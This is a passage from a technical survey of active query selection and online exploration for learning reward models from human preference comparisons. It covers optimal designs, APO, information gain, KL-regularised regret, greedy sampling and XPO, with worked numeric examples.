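Mukherjee and colleagues extend the theorem to lists of K answers that a rater ranks, where each list contributes the difference vectors of all its pairs. With d features, some optimal plan uses at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct queries, however large the pool, so 36 features need at most 666. The plan may include many labels for the same query. For a fixed K, the largest squared error in a fitted gap is of order d²/n. One factor of d comes from the confidence ellipsoid and the other from the widths.

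Uniform sampling has no such guarantee. In an example by Mukherjee and colleagues, only one of L queries tests one of the features. Uniform sampling gives that query about n/L of the n labels, and the same proof yields an error bound of order dL/n. With d = 3 features and L = 10,000 queries, this is more than 3,000 times the bound for the optimal design.

In practice the advantage is smaller. Mukherjee and colleagues took 2,000 questions with two answers each from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, built 36 features from text embeddings and simulated the raters. Their design needed 300 labels to order the answers as well as uniform sampling did with 1,000. They say uniform sampling is often hard to beat because it does well when the features already cover the space evenly.

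Scheid and colleagues' bound on the worst-prompt loss requires a linear reward and a known limit on the size of the weights.

### What the raters' choices can add

Suppose raters gave numerical scores with noise of constant variance instead of choosing between answers. The covariance of the error in θ̂ would then be proportional to V⁻¹, whatever the scores were. If the only goal were to shrink the widths, the learner could plan the best queries in advance, without seeing any scores.

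Comparisons differ because the information in a choice depends on the slope of σ at the true gap. The relevant matrix is

H = Σ σ′(z·θ*) z zᵀ,

and the learner can't compute it without an estimate of θ*. Early choices provide one, so the learner can move labels away from saturated pairs. The choices also show which pairs already have a clear winner and which answers are too poor to be worth ranking, and neither of these is visible in the features.

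How much the slopes matter depends on the range of the rewards. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid estimating the slopes by replacing them all with a common lower bound. They also tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit for pairs. Their theory assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so two rewards differ by at most 2 and the slopes lie between 0.105 and 0.25. If the differences in their tests were in a similar range, reweighting pairs by a factor of at most 2.4 could not change the plan much.

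### Active Preference Optimization

Active Preference Optimization (APO), the algorithm of Das and colleagues, updates the slopes after every label. It starts from θ̂ = 0 and repeats four steps.

1. Compute H at the current estimate, adding a small λ to the diagonal.
2. For each prompt, find the two answers whose difference vector has the largest width, measured by the inverse of H.
3. Take the prompt on which this largest width is greatest, and ask a rater to compare the two answers.
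4. Refit θ̂ by maximum likelihood within a ball of radius B.

After T labels, APO averages all its past estimates, and the final policy gives the answer with the highest reward under the average. With high probability, its loss on the worst prompt is at most of order

B^1.5 · d · √(κ/T),

up to logarithms and an unspecified constant.

The proof resembles the one for MaxInP, without the elimination step. The final policy is greedy, so its loss on any prompt depends on the width of the pair made up of the best answer and the one the policy chooses. That pair may never have been queried, but APO always queries the widest pair, so its width can't exceed that of the pair APO queried. The elliptical potential lemma then bounds the sum of the queried pairs' widths.

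The bound contains √κ, while the bound for an earlier method that drew the second answer at random contained κ. Das and colleagues believe that √κ is unavoidable when loss is measured in reward. This fits the Fisher information from the previous section, which implies that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to κ.

Their experiments use a simpler version that asks for labels in batches and measures widths with V, which leaves out the slopes. The features stay fixed, so the raters' choices don't affect the queries. The results show the value of selecting pairs by their features, but they don't test adaptivity.

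One experiment used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the rater and GPT-2 as the language model. A reward model trained on the 5% of the 5,000 pairs that APO chose predicted new preferences better than one trained on a random 40%. The other experiment used 8,000 pairs from the Anthropic dialogues, with a large reward model as the rater. Das and colleagues included 4,500 near-ties in this pool so that selection would matter. Policies trained on 2,000 labels chosen by APO beat those trained on random labels 60% to 40%, according to the same reward model. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran APO on their own sample of the Anthropic data, it did about as well as uniform sampling.

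APO selects both answers for their uncertainty and ignores their quality. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) keeps APO's rule for choosing prompts but compares the answer with the highest fitted reward against a rival chosen by an optimistic estimate of its reward. Verma, Lin and colleagues argue that comparisons between poor answers give little information about which answer is best. They model rewards with a neural network and state a bound on the worst-prompt loss that improves on APO's by a factor of about √d, with an effective dimension in place of d.

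That improvement depends on the smallest eigenvalue of V growing in proportion to T, so the queries must keep testing every direction. The theorem assumes only an upper bound on the expected value of z zᵀ, which doesn't guarantee this growth. A learner that always asked the same query would satisfy the assumption without testing any other direction.

### A prompt that uniform sampling misses

Das and colleagues argue against uniform sampling with an example in which the draws usually miss the one prompt that differs from the rest. For instance, suppose there are N = 10,000 prompts with two answers each, and T = 100 labels. The difference vector is (1, 0) on 9,999 common prompts and (−0.5, 0.87) on one odd prompt, and the true weights are (9.21, 15.95). The better answer's reward is then higher by ln(N − 1) = 9.21 on every prompt, and raters choose it 99.99% of the time.

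The probability that all 100 draws are common prompts is 0.9999^100 = 0.990. If they are, the probability that all 100 raters choose the better answer is also 0.990, so both happen with probability 0.98. When both happen, the log loss depends only on the first weight and keeps falling as that weight grows. The fitted weights therefore lie on the edge of the allowed ball, which has radius 18.42, at θ̂ = (18.42, 0). On the odd prompt, the fitted lead of the better answer is −0.5 × 18.42 = −9.21, so the policy gives the worse answer and loses 9.21.

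The average loss is again only 0.0009 per prompt. Uniform sampling takes 10,000 draws on average to reach the odd prompt, and a single correct vote on it is then enough to reverse the fitted sign and end the failure. The theorem avoids this recovery by setting N much larger than T, so it does not show that uniform sampling keeps failing on a fixed pool as labels accumulate.

APO solves this example almost immediately. All the widths start equal, but after one label on a common prompt, the odd prompt has the largest width, so APO queries it next. If both raters choose correctly, the maximum likelihood estimate after these two labels is exactly θ*.

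However, APO's theorem guarantees nothing here, because its bound is far above 9.21, the most any policy can lose. Measured at the true weights alone, κ is about N, or 10,000, and the bound is about 1,600 even without its constant and logarithms. The theorem requires κ to be taken over the whole ball, which raises it to about N² and the bound to 160,000. Even with the smaller κ, the bound would fall below 9.21 only after about 2.9 million labels, by which time uniform sampling would have drawn the odd prompt about 290 times. The lower bound for uniform sampling requires T far below N, and on these examples the upper bound for APO is useful only when T is far above N, so the two theorems together do not prove that APO does better.

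A modified example does separate the two methods. The proof uses a reward scale that grows with N so that every rater agrees and the fit has a unique solution. A small penalty on the weights would also make the solution unique, and it would set the untested weight to zero. We can then keep the same difference vectors and shrink the weights to (1, 1.73), so that every gap is 1 and κ is 9.5. With N = 100 million prompts and a million labels, uniform sampling misses the one odd prompt 99% of the time and then loses 1 in reward on it. APO's bound is about 0.34 times its unspecified constant and keeps shrinking as T grows, so a large enough N separates the methods.

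Even this version doesn't show that the raters' choices help select queries. The odd prompt stands out by its features before labelling starts, and a D-optimal design would give it half the labels.

### Pairs that already have a clear winner

A design that only shrinks widths can use labels on pairs whose better answer is already clear. Suppose the fitted gap is 4 ± 3 for one pair and 0.2 ± 1 for another. APO would ask about the first pair because its error bar is wider. But that pair's gap lies between 1 and 7, so its first answer is better, while the second pair's gap could be positive or negative. Zhao and Jun (2026) build their methods on this objection in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They aim to get the sign of the gap right for every pair in the pool, with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few labels as possible.

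The sign is safe once the error bar is smaller than the gap. After t labels the error bar is proportional to width/√t, so the number of labels a pair needs is proportional to (width/gap)². Zhao and Jun therefore choose the shares that minimise the largest such ratio:

ρ* = min_π max_z [ zᵀ H_π⁻¹ z / (z·θ*)² ], where H_π = Σ π(z) σ′(z·θ*) z zᵀ.

A G-optimal design includes neither the denominator nor the slopes. Since θ* is unknown, the algorithm works in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal warm-up, then repeatedly computes a design for the pairs still undecided, collects the labels, and drops every pair whose fitted gap exceeds the current precision, which halves each round. At the end, it asks raters all the queries from the main rounds again and fits the final model to the new labels alone. It can't use the old labels because they influenced which queries it asked, and its sharp confidence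 bound doesn't hold when the labels affect the choice of queries.

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most of order ρ*, plus terms of order κd² that don't grow as the smallest gap shrinks. Zhao and Jun also prove that any method that is reliable on every problem of this kind needs at least (8/κ)·ρ*·ln(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average, where 1/κ in this bound is the slope at the largest true gap. The proof takes the pair with the worst ratio and shifts θ* just far enough to reverse the sign of that pair's gap. The shift barely changes the raters' choices, so telling the original weights from the shifted ones takes many labels.

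If no gap exceeds 1, the factor 8/κ is about 1.6, and the bounds match closely in their dependence on ρ*. If gaps can reach 5, the factor is only 0.05. The additional terms can also dominate. For 100 pairs with 15 features, gaps up to 1 and δ = 0.05, the warm-up alone would take more than six million labels.

Zhao and Jun's practical rule is much simpler. It asks about the pair with the largest value of

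error bar − |fitted gap|,

which they call the remaining uncertainty. They compare it with APO on d pairs that each test a separate feature, where every gap is 1 except for one small gap ε. APO spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about d/ε² of them before every sign is certain. The new rule stops asking about a pair once its sign is clear, and it needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, before constants and logarithms.

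Whether this saving matters depends on what the reward model is for. A policy that gets the near-tie wrong loses only 0.1 in reward. If the gap were 0.001, finding its sign would take on the order of a million labels and prevent a loss of only 0.001. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model has to rank all the answers to a prompt, including the second and third best, but this doesn't justify using more labels on smaller differences.

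The greedy rule is easier to defend than the goal of getting every sign right. If the fitted winner of a pair is actually worse, the fitted and true gaps have opposite signs, so the error is the sum of their sizes. When the error bar holds, the true gap is therefore at most the remaining uncertainty, and a policy that trusts the fitted winner loses at most that much reward. A learner that can tolerate a loss of 0.1 could follow the same rule and stop when no pair's remaining uncertainty exceeds 0.1.

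Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on the Anthropic dialogues, training only a linear reward on top of fixed embeddings from a small language model. Over 50 random splits, rewards trained on the rule's selections consistently predicted held-out preferences better than those from five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the pair with the smallest fitted gap, started slowly but nearly caught up. When the reward models were used to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the greedy rule also did best on average, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. Its lead was smallest over D-optimal selection. Each pair in this dataset has only one recorded label, so near-ties could not be settled by repeating a query.

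A synthetic test of the round-based algorithm shows the weakness of looking only at small gaps. Of its 100 pairs, 60 had gaps between 0.61 and 1. The other 40 had gaps below 0.1, and their difference vectors varied in only two directions out of 15. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on those 40 and left most other directions nearly untested, so it did far worse than every other method. Zhao and Jun's algorithm did best, with a warm-up of 75 labels instead of the millions in the theorem. The score was the share of pairs whose fitted gap exceeded an estimated error bar, which is close to what the algorithm optimises and doesn't measure how many signs were right.

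### Selection rules on a pool of five pairs

Some selection rules start from a probability distribution over the weights. Robotics researchers have often used one of these, volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues applied to preference queries in 2017. It picks the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most probability from the current distribution. If p̄ is the chance that the first option wins, averaged over the plausible weights, the score for two options is 2p̄(1 − p̄), which is highest when p̄ is one half.

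In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out that a pair of identical options always achieves this maximum, so a robot that followed the rule exactly would keep showing the same movement twice. They conclude that volume removal works in practice because the optimisation is hard, and programs find only a local optimum that happens to be informative. Even then, the questions can be nearly unanswerable, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

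Their alternative is information gain:

H(p̄) − average of H(p),

where p is the chance that the first option wins under one particular set of weights, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy in bits, and the average runs over the plausible weights. The first term is large when the learner can't predict the answer. The second term subtracts the part of that uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the weights, because the rater finds the choice difficult. Identical options score zero, the lowest possible value.

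*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses D-optimal design with the slopes included. It chooses the pairs that maximise the determinant of Σ p̂(1 − p̂) z zᵀ, where p̂ is the fitted win probability and p̂(1 − p̂) is the slope of σ at the fitted gap. A second version adds the information from past labels before taking the determinant. For a single new pair, this version picks the one with the largest product of slope and squared width.

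The running example shows how these rules differ. Suppose a useful step is known to be worth 1, and a warning is equally likely to be worth 0 or 3. The fitted value of a warning is 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. In the table, the width is the standard deviation of the reward gap, and the remaining uncertainty is calculated with an error bar of two standard deviations.

| Pair and difference vector | Chance that the first wins, if a warning is worth 0 or 3 | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Width | Slope × width² | Remaining uncertainty |
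|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer twice (0, 0) | 50% or 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One more step (1, 0) | 73% or 73% | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| A warning against one more step (−1, 1) | 27% or 88% | 0.49 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.53 | 2.5 |
| A warning against no warning (0, 1) | 50% or 95% | 0.40 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| A warning and three more steps against neither (3, 1) | 95% or 99.8% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.02 | −1.5 |

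Volume removal picks the pair of identical answers. It also gives nearly the same score to (1, 0) and (0, 1), although this learner can learn something only from the second. A rule based on width alone avoids both useless pairs but scores the other three equally, even though (3, 1) is so lopsided that the raters' choice would reveal almost nothing. Information gain, the Fisher-information rule of Shen and colleagues, and Zhao and Jun's greedy rule all choose (−1, 1), the trade-off in the prompt about mixing cleaning products.

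The pair (−1, 1) fits both the advice to ask easy questions and Zhao and Jun's preference for near-ties, though the two seem to conflict, because a fitted gap near zero can arise in two ways. The learner may have good evidence that two answers are equally good, in which case another label is mostly noise. Or some plausible weights may score one answer much higher while others score its rival higher. The rater knows which answer is right, so will then find the question fairly easy. Uncertainty sampling uses only the fitted gap, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

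Bıyık and colleagues also tested whether people find such questions easier. Fifteen participants answered questions about simulated driving and throwing, and twelve about a real robot arm. Each answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. They were asked about the robot's resulting behaviour only on the two simulated tasks, and on both they preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions. In simulations, learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal, even when raters could answer "about equal", an option that stops identical pairs from being optimal.

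Information gain also provides a stopping rule. If each question carries a penalty in the same units, the learner should stop once no question's expected gain exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues prove that looking several questions ahead would not change this decision, because under their model a set of questions can't be expected to provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone.

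### Fisher information with a learned representation

A neural reward model has no fixed features, so Shen and colleagues use the output of its last hidden layer as φ. After each batch of labels, they retrain the whole network and recompute the features and slopes. Finding the best batch exactly is infeasible, so they start from a hypothetical batch containing the whole candidate pool and score each pair by how fast the determinant would change with that pair's weight. This is fast, but it scores pairs one at a time, so it may select several that test the same direction.

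They compared eight selection rules using embeddings from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on the helpful and harmless parts of the Anthropic data, with a strong reward model as the rater. The two Fisher-information rules gave the best rankings of answers, and their results varied least between runs. One of the other rules also maximises a determinant and differs from the basic Fisher-information rule only in leaving out the slopes, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of what the slopes add. The slopes helped here, unlike in the tests of Mukherjee and colleagues. A likely reason is that nothing confined the rewards to a narrow range, so the pool could contain many saturated pairs.

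The Fisher-information rules also did better with batches of 125 labels than with batches of 1,000. More frequent updates improve both the estimated slopes and the features, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Every rule usually learned faster when the pool included comparisons between answers to different prompts. In such a pair, features of the prompt no longer cancel in z, so the choices also give information about differences in reward level between prompts. But a rater then has to judge whether one person's question got a better answer than someone else's. The experiment used a reward model as the rater, which could compare two scores, so the results don't show how reliably people would make these judgments.

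## Online learning with a penalty for leaving the reference model

When a language model trains online, nobody has to select queries. In the simplest loop, the current model writes two answers to each new prompt, a rater compares them, and the program refits the model before the next prompt arrives. Several theorems show that such loops learn quickly if the training objective penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. However, the guarantees get exponentially worse as the penalty weakens, which is the main argument for adding deliberate exploration.

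### The objective and its regret

The objective is again J, the average reward minus a KL penalty of strength 1/η (written β in many papers) for leaving π_ref. The policy that maximises J, here called π*, weights each answer's probability under π_ref by e^(ηr), which shifts probability towards better answers.

On the prompt about mixing cleaning products, the answer with the warning has a reward of 4 and the answer without it has a reward of 2. Suppose π_ref includes the warning 1% of the time. With η = 3, the tilt multiplies the odds of a warning by e^6, or about 403, so π* gives the warning 80% of the time. With η = 1, it does so only 7% of the time.

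Regularised regret is the sum over rounds of J(π*) − J(π_t), where π_t is the learner's policy in round t. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, writes each term as (1/η)·KL(π_t‖π*), which is zero only when the learner matches all the probabilities in π*. With η = 3, a policy that always gives the warning therefore has a regularised regret of 0.07 on every mixing prompt, although it never loses reward. π* has no regularised regret but loses 0.39 in reward per prompt, or 3,900 over 10,000 such prompts. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, caution that low regularised regret does not guarantee low ordinary regret, especially when the penalty is strong.

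Regularised regret also usually covers only one of the two answers in a query. The online algorithm of Wu and colleagues samples the first answer from the current policy and the second from π_ref. If a user asked about mixing cleaning products, the second answer would still omit the warning 99% of the time. Even once the first answer came from π*, average regret over both answers would stay near 1.2 per prompt, so a logarithmic bound on regularised regret, which measures progress towards a different target, doesn't improve on the √T bounds for linear duels.

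### Why ordinary sampling keeps testing every answer

For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability ratio between a candidate policy and π_ref is at most e^η, as noted earlier, and at least e^(−η). The lower limit is the useful one for exploration because it means a KL-regularised policy still gives underrated answers occasionally, and the resulting comparisons can correct the mistake. An elimination algorithm such as MaxInP never shows a discarded option again.

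How soon that happens depends on η. The wine-stain data gave a fitted gap of −1.10 on the mixing prompt, where the true gap is 2. The table shows how a policy built on this wrong gap behaves. A useful query compares an answer with the warning to one without it.

| η | π* gives the warning | The misfitted policy gives the warning | Mixing prompts per useful query, both answers from the misfitted policy | The same, one answer from π_ref |
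|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.34% | 150 | 75 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.11% | 450 | 90 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.04% | 1,300 | 96 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.004% | 12,000 | 100 |

As the penalty weakens, the correct policy gives the warning more often but the misfitted policy gives it less often, so the mistake causes a larger loss and takes longer to correct. Taking one answer from π_ref keeps the rate of useful queries almost constant.

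Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that drawing both answers from the current policy can stall learning under a weak penalty, even if π_ref has good coverage. Suppose π_ref gives two answers equally often, η is 10, and a few unlucky votes leave the better answer with a fitted reward 1 lower than the other's. Pairs drawn from the current policy then include both answers about once in 11,000 queries. If one answer in each pair comes from π_ref instead, half of all queries include both.

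### Squared errors and logarithmic regret

As with fixed datasets, the loss in J depends on the squared reward error. To see why, let Z(r) be the average of e^(ηr) over π_ref's answers to a prompt. The largest possible J on that prompt is (1/η) ln Z(r*), where r* is the true reward. For the policy π̂ built on a fitted reward r̂,

J(π̂) = (1/η) ln Z(r̂) + average over π̂ of (r* − r̂).

The right side is the tangent to the convex function (1/η) ln Z at r̂, evaluated at r*. Regret is therefore the gap between the function and this tangent at r*, so it has no first-order term in the reward error. It equals η/2 times the variance of that error under some policy between π̂ and π*.

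Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, explain that earlier analyses discarded the KL terms at this step. This left a sum of widths, as in the proof for MaxInP, which gives a √T bound. When regret depends on squared widths, the elliptical potential lemma directly bounds their sum at order d ln T. In the earlier one-feature example, the widths over 10,000 rounds sum to about 198, and their squares to 9.8.

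The variance in the formula is taken under an intermediate policy, which may favour answers that are rare in the data. The available proofs handle this problem using either optimism or the bounded probability ratio, and only the second approach introduces an exponential factor.

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, KL-UCB, is optimistic. It adds a margin of error to every fitted reward before using the rewards to tilt π_ref. With high probability, these optimistic rewards are never below the true ones, so the squared error under the in-between policy is at most the squared error under the policy that generates the answers. The regret is of order η·D·ln(NT), where N is the number of candidate reward functions and D is their eluder dimension. For linear rewards, this is about ηd², up to logarithmic factors. The theorem is for numerical rewards, and Zhao and colleagues say that techniques from dueling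 bandits extend it to comparisons.

For K options with numerical rewards and no context, Ji and colleagues show that this improvement lasts only while η is below √(T/K). Up to logarithms, the best possible regret is ηK below that point and √(KT), the ordinary bandit rate, above it, where the penalty is weaker. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, the change comes at η ≈ 32.

### Greedy sampling

Wu and colleagues instead use the fitted reward without an error bar. They call this greedy sampling, although the policy stays random because it is a tilted version of π_ref. After each comparison, their algorithm refits the reward by maximum likelihood on all the data and recomputes the tilt. Because the ratio is bounded, they can replace every policy in the proof with π_ref, which generates one answer in each query. The regret is again logarithmic in T, both for the Bradley-Terry model and for preferences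 that no reward function can represent.

Each change of policy in the proof introduces a factor exponential in η. Wu and colleagues state their bound with a factor of e^η, and Ji and colleagues give the full dependence as η·e^(2η). That dependence gives a factor of about 7 at η = 1, 1,200 at η = 3 and 5 billion at η = 10, before multiplying by D·ln(NT). A logarithmic bound can therefore be larger than the most a learner could lose in a billion rounds. For other reward scales, the exponent is the reward range times η, or equivalently the range divided by the penalty strength 1/η.

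Wu and colleagues ask whether the exponential factor is necessary. In their simulations with six answers and η = 1, greedy sampling had slightly more regret than optimistic versions, and its regret grew at about the same rate. These runs give little evidence about large η, where the bounds differ most.

In September 2026, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension from the bound. Their argument for numerical rewards is short. After t rounds, the squared error of the fitted reward, averaged over the policies used so far, is about ln(NT)/t. Any two candidate policies differ by a factor of at most e^(2η) on any answer, so the squared error under the in-between policy is at most e^(2η) times larger. Summing 1/t over rounds gives regret of order

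η·e^(2η)·ln T·ln(NT),

and the paper extends the result to comparisons.

Greedy sampling therefore has a better bound than optimism only if the penalty is strong. For linear rewards, D is about d ln T, so the two bounds cross near e^(2η) = d. With rewards between 0 and 1, that is η ≈ 1.2 for ten features and η ≈ 4.2 for 4,096. Both are upper bounds with unknown constants, so comparing them doesn't establish which method would do better on a given problem.

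Penalties other than KL divergence also have this property. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) allows any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. In its model, the chance that one answer beats another depends on φᵀΘφ′, where φ and φ′ are the two answers' feature vectors and Θ is a matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. The model can represent cycles, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there may be no best answer. The target is therefore an equilibrium policy. The regret in a round is how far the value of the learner's policy against its strongest opponent, including penalties, falls below one half.

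The proof bounds this gap in terms of itself. If the gap is X, strong convexity implies that the learner's policy is within a distance of about √(ηX) of its strongest opponent. Because Θᵀ = −Θ, estimation errors would cancel if the two policies were identical, so the main effect of these errors is at most the distance between the policies times the size of the error. So X is at most about √(ηX) times the error, and therefore at most about η times the squared error.

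Under greedy sampling, regret is then at most of order

ηd⁴(ln T)²/C_min or d²√(T/C_min), whichever is smaller.

The bound has no factor exponential in η, but the theorem assumes feature coverage, with C_min measuring its strength. With d = 10, η = 1 and C_min = 1, and ignoring constants, the polylogarithmic bound becomes the smaller of the two bounds only after about two billion rounds.

### Finding only the best answer

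Picking a single answer with the fitted reward does not require recovering all the probabilities in π*. Kang therefore measures the reward lost by choosing the answer that the fitted reward ranks first, and calls this temperature-zero regret. Both answers in each query still come from the current random policy. Under Kang's assumptions, the expected sum of this regret stays below a constant however many rounds there are. This is because a reward function that ranks the wrong answer first predicts comparisons noticeably worse than the true reward does, and the probability that it still fits the observed comparisons best falls exponentially with their number.

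The constant again grows exponentially with η. If rewards lie between −B and B, the bound for pairwise comparisons grows like e^(8ηB). If B = 1, η = 1 and every reward function with a wrong top answer has an average log loss at least 0.1 above the minimum, the bound is several hundred million times the largest possible loss in one round. Raising η to 2 multiplies the bound by about 3,000.

The assumptions are also stronger than they first appear. Every reward function in the class that the learner fits, not only the true one, must have a best answer that leads all others by a fixed margin. The ball of weights used in the linear theory violates this because it contains θ = 0, under which all answers tie. Kang acknowledges that the paper's simulation violates it too. In that simulation, temperature-zero regret was nearly zero before round 100 for η = 1, 2 and 3, far better than the bound suggests.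 But π_ref gave all six answers equally often, so the simulation did not test the hard case for sampling without exploration.

### When the reference almost never gives the best answer

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards 0 and 1, and π_ref gives the better one once in a million times. With η = 20, the tilt raises this to 99.8% of the time under π*. If the learner starts from π_ref and draws both answers from its current policy, nearly every query compares the common answer with itself, so the fit leaves the policy unchanged. The better answer takes about 500,000 queries to appear, and the learner loses 0.31 in J on each of them. This is consistent with a logarithmic regret bound, because the bound's constant at η = 20 is far larger than the total loss over these queries.

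An optimistic learner tries the unseen answer much sooner. With numerical rewards, KL-UCB gives that answer an optimistic reward of 1, while the error bar on the common answer's reward shrinks with every observation. After a few hundred rounds, the two optimistic rewards differ by about 0.7, and e^(20 × 0.7) is enough to offset odds of one in a million.

Xie and colleagues prove a general version of the failure for online DPO, which refits the policy to all comparisons so far using the DPO objective and samples both answers from that policy. For any η above about 11.5, there is a two-answer problem on which, with constant probability, every policy in the first ½·e^(η/8) rounds has a J at least 1/8 below the best. So some exponential dependence on η is unavoidable, at least with this way of sampling.

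Their algorithm, XPO, draws one answer from the current policy and one from π_ref, and minimises

DPO loss + α Σ ln π(ã),

where the sum runs over the answers ã that π_ref has written so far. The second term rewards the policy for moving probability away from those answers. It is a form of optimism because DPO's implied reward, (1/η) ln(π/π_ref), equals the true reward minus a constant for each prompt, and for the optimal policy that constant is the largest achievable J. Lower probabilities on π_ref's answers imply a larger constant, and therefore a belief that something better exists. In the two-answer example, the DPO loss is indifferent between policies until the rare answer appears, so even a small bonus moves probability towards it.

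With rewards between 0 and R, the best policy that XPO finds in T rounds has a shortfall in J of order

(V + R)·e^(2R)·√(C·ln N/T),

up to logarithms in T. Here N is the number of candidate policies, and V limits the rewards that they can imply. The coverability C is the smallest possible value of the largest ratio π/μ, over all candidate policies π and answers, if someone could choose the sampling distribution μ freely. In the two-answer problem C is at most 2, however rarely π_ref gives the better answer. The e^(2R) comes from saturation and does not depend on the penalty.

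Because the bound has no factor of e^η, Xie and colleagues can let the penalty shrink as T grows and obtain a guarantee for ordinary reward, which greedy sampling's bounds do not provide. However, their bound grows as √T rather than logarithmically. The bonus also makes the optimisation non-convex, and C can be very large for long texts unless the candidate policies share a lot of structure.

The two theorems separate XPO from online DPO only when the penalty is very weak. With R = V = 1 and C = 2, XPO's bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 1/8 after about 28,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound for online DPO reaches that number only when η is almost 90. The one-in-a-million example shows that online DPO can have trouble at a much smaller η if π_ref is bad enough.

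### A bonus computed from past comparisons

Zhang and colleagues, whose method DEPO was discussed earlier, argued in May 2026 that existing exploration bonuses can also be unreliable. Methods such as XPO define the bonus as an average over answers from some policy, and a limited set of past comparisons may give a poor estimate of that average. A few unlucky votes can then make the policy stop giving a type of answer before there is enough evidence against it.

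DEPO measures how well past queries have tested each direction in a feature space. To compute an answer's features, it averages a frozen language model's last-layer activations over the answer and projects the result to a fixed number of dimensions. It then computes the width of every pair of answers in these features. The ideal objective adds a multiple of the width to the predicted reward gap between the policy's answer and a recent policy's answer, so pairs in poorly tested directions get an optimistic win probability.

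The version that trains a language model is more limited. To save computation, it sums the bonus over past queries, using the widths of pairs that raters have already compared, instead of sampling new answers. This can help restore probability to an answer that the policy sampled once and then stopped producing. But the bonus has no term for an answer that has never appeared in a query, so the policy reaches such an answer only if learning about similar ones happens to raise its probability.

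The regret analysis also assumes that every policy DEPO could reach generates queries that test all directions at some minimum rate. Under this diversity condition, the widths shrink steadily whether or not the objective includes a bonus. The condition is least likely to hold on the problems that motivate exploration, where good answers almost never appear.

### When the current policy's samples are enough

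As the current policy improves, sampling from it may generate better queries, an advantage that bounds based on the starting policy don't account for. On the mixing prompt, 2% of pairs drawn from π_ref compare an answer that has the warning with one that lacks it, compared with 32% of pairs drawn from π* at η = 3.

Kim and colleagues prove this for online DPO with large batches and no exploration bonus. If each batch exceeds a threshold size, the fitted policy has better coverage, so the next batch is more informative and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. The algorithm fits each new policy to the latest batch alone, so with n labels per batch the error can't keep shrinking far below 1/√n unless the batches grow. The threshold may be as high as e^(2R), where R limits how far the target's weights are from the starting policy's. That is about 22,000 labels at R = 5 and 500 million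 at R = 10, although the threshold can be much lower when the features of good and bad answers overlap.

The first batch is therefore decisive. A practical test is to multiply the number of labels by the chance that a query pairs a good answer with a worse one. If 1% of prompts are mixing prompts and π_ref gives the warning 1% of the time, about one query in 5,000 is useful, so 50,000 labels include about ten useful queries. With a true gap of 2, the majority of ten votes favours the right answer more than 99% of the time. Ordinary sampling is then enough, provided the learner keeps its old comparisons or continues to draw some answers from π_ref.

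Selecting queries would still save labels. If the model writes sixteen answers to a mixing prompt, at least one includes the warning 15% of the time. A rule that detected the untested feature could therefore find a useful pair about seven times as often as drawing two answers at random. Kim and colleagues propose a sampler that combines the current policy with a G-optimal design computed before training. This sampler removes the dependence on the starting policy's coverage and converges in two rounds, but it must be able to sample any answer the design selects.

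If π_ref gives the warning once in a million answers, 50,000 labels almost certainly include no useful query, and sampling sixteen candidates per prompt hardly improves the odds. A selection rule can only choose among the answers it is given, so the learner needs a different source of answers, such as a policy trained with an exploration bonus, a stronger model or a person who writes the missing answer.

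## Which guarantees survive a change in how queries are chosen

Teams often collect comparisons for one purpose and use them for another. They may choose queries actively and then fit a reward model as if the queries came from a fixed distribution, or train a policy for one group of users and release it to another. The table lists the main guarantees and whether each holds for both active and fixed queries.

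| Guarantee | Independent queries from a fixed distribution | Adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence ellipsoid for all directions at once | Holds | Holds, with about d ln n in place of d |
| Error bar for one direction, without a factor of √d | Holds | Fails in general |
| Squared widths of the queries asked sum to about d ln T | Holds | Holds |
| Small width for every pair in the pool | Fails for rare directions | Holds if the learner always asks about the most uncertain pair |
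| Regret divided by T limits the final policy's suboptimality | No useful regret bound to convert | Holds if prompts arrive independently |
| Best fit to the natural mix of queries when the reward model is wrong | Holds | Fails without importance weights |

### Confidence ellipsoids

The proof of a confidence ellipsoid needs a bound on the accumulated rater noise,

g = Σ z (y − σ(z·θ*)).

Adaptive queries make the terms of this sum depend on one another. Each term still has mean zero given everything before it, as in the regret proof for MaxInP, so the running sum is a martingale.

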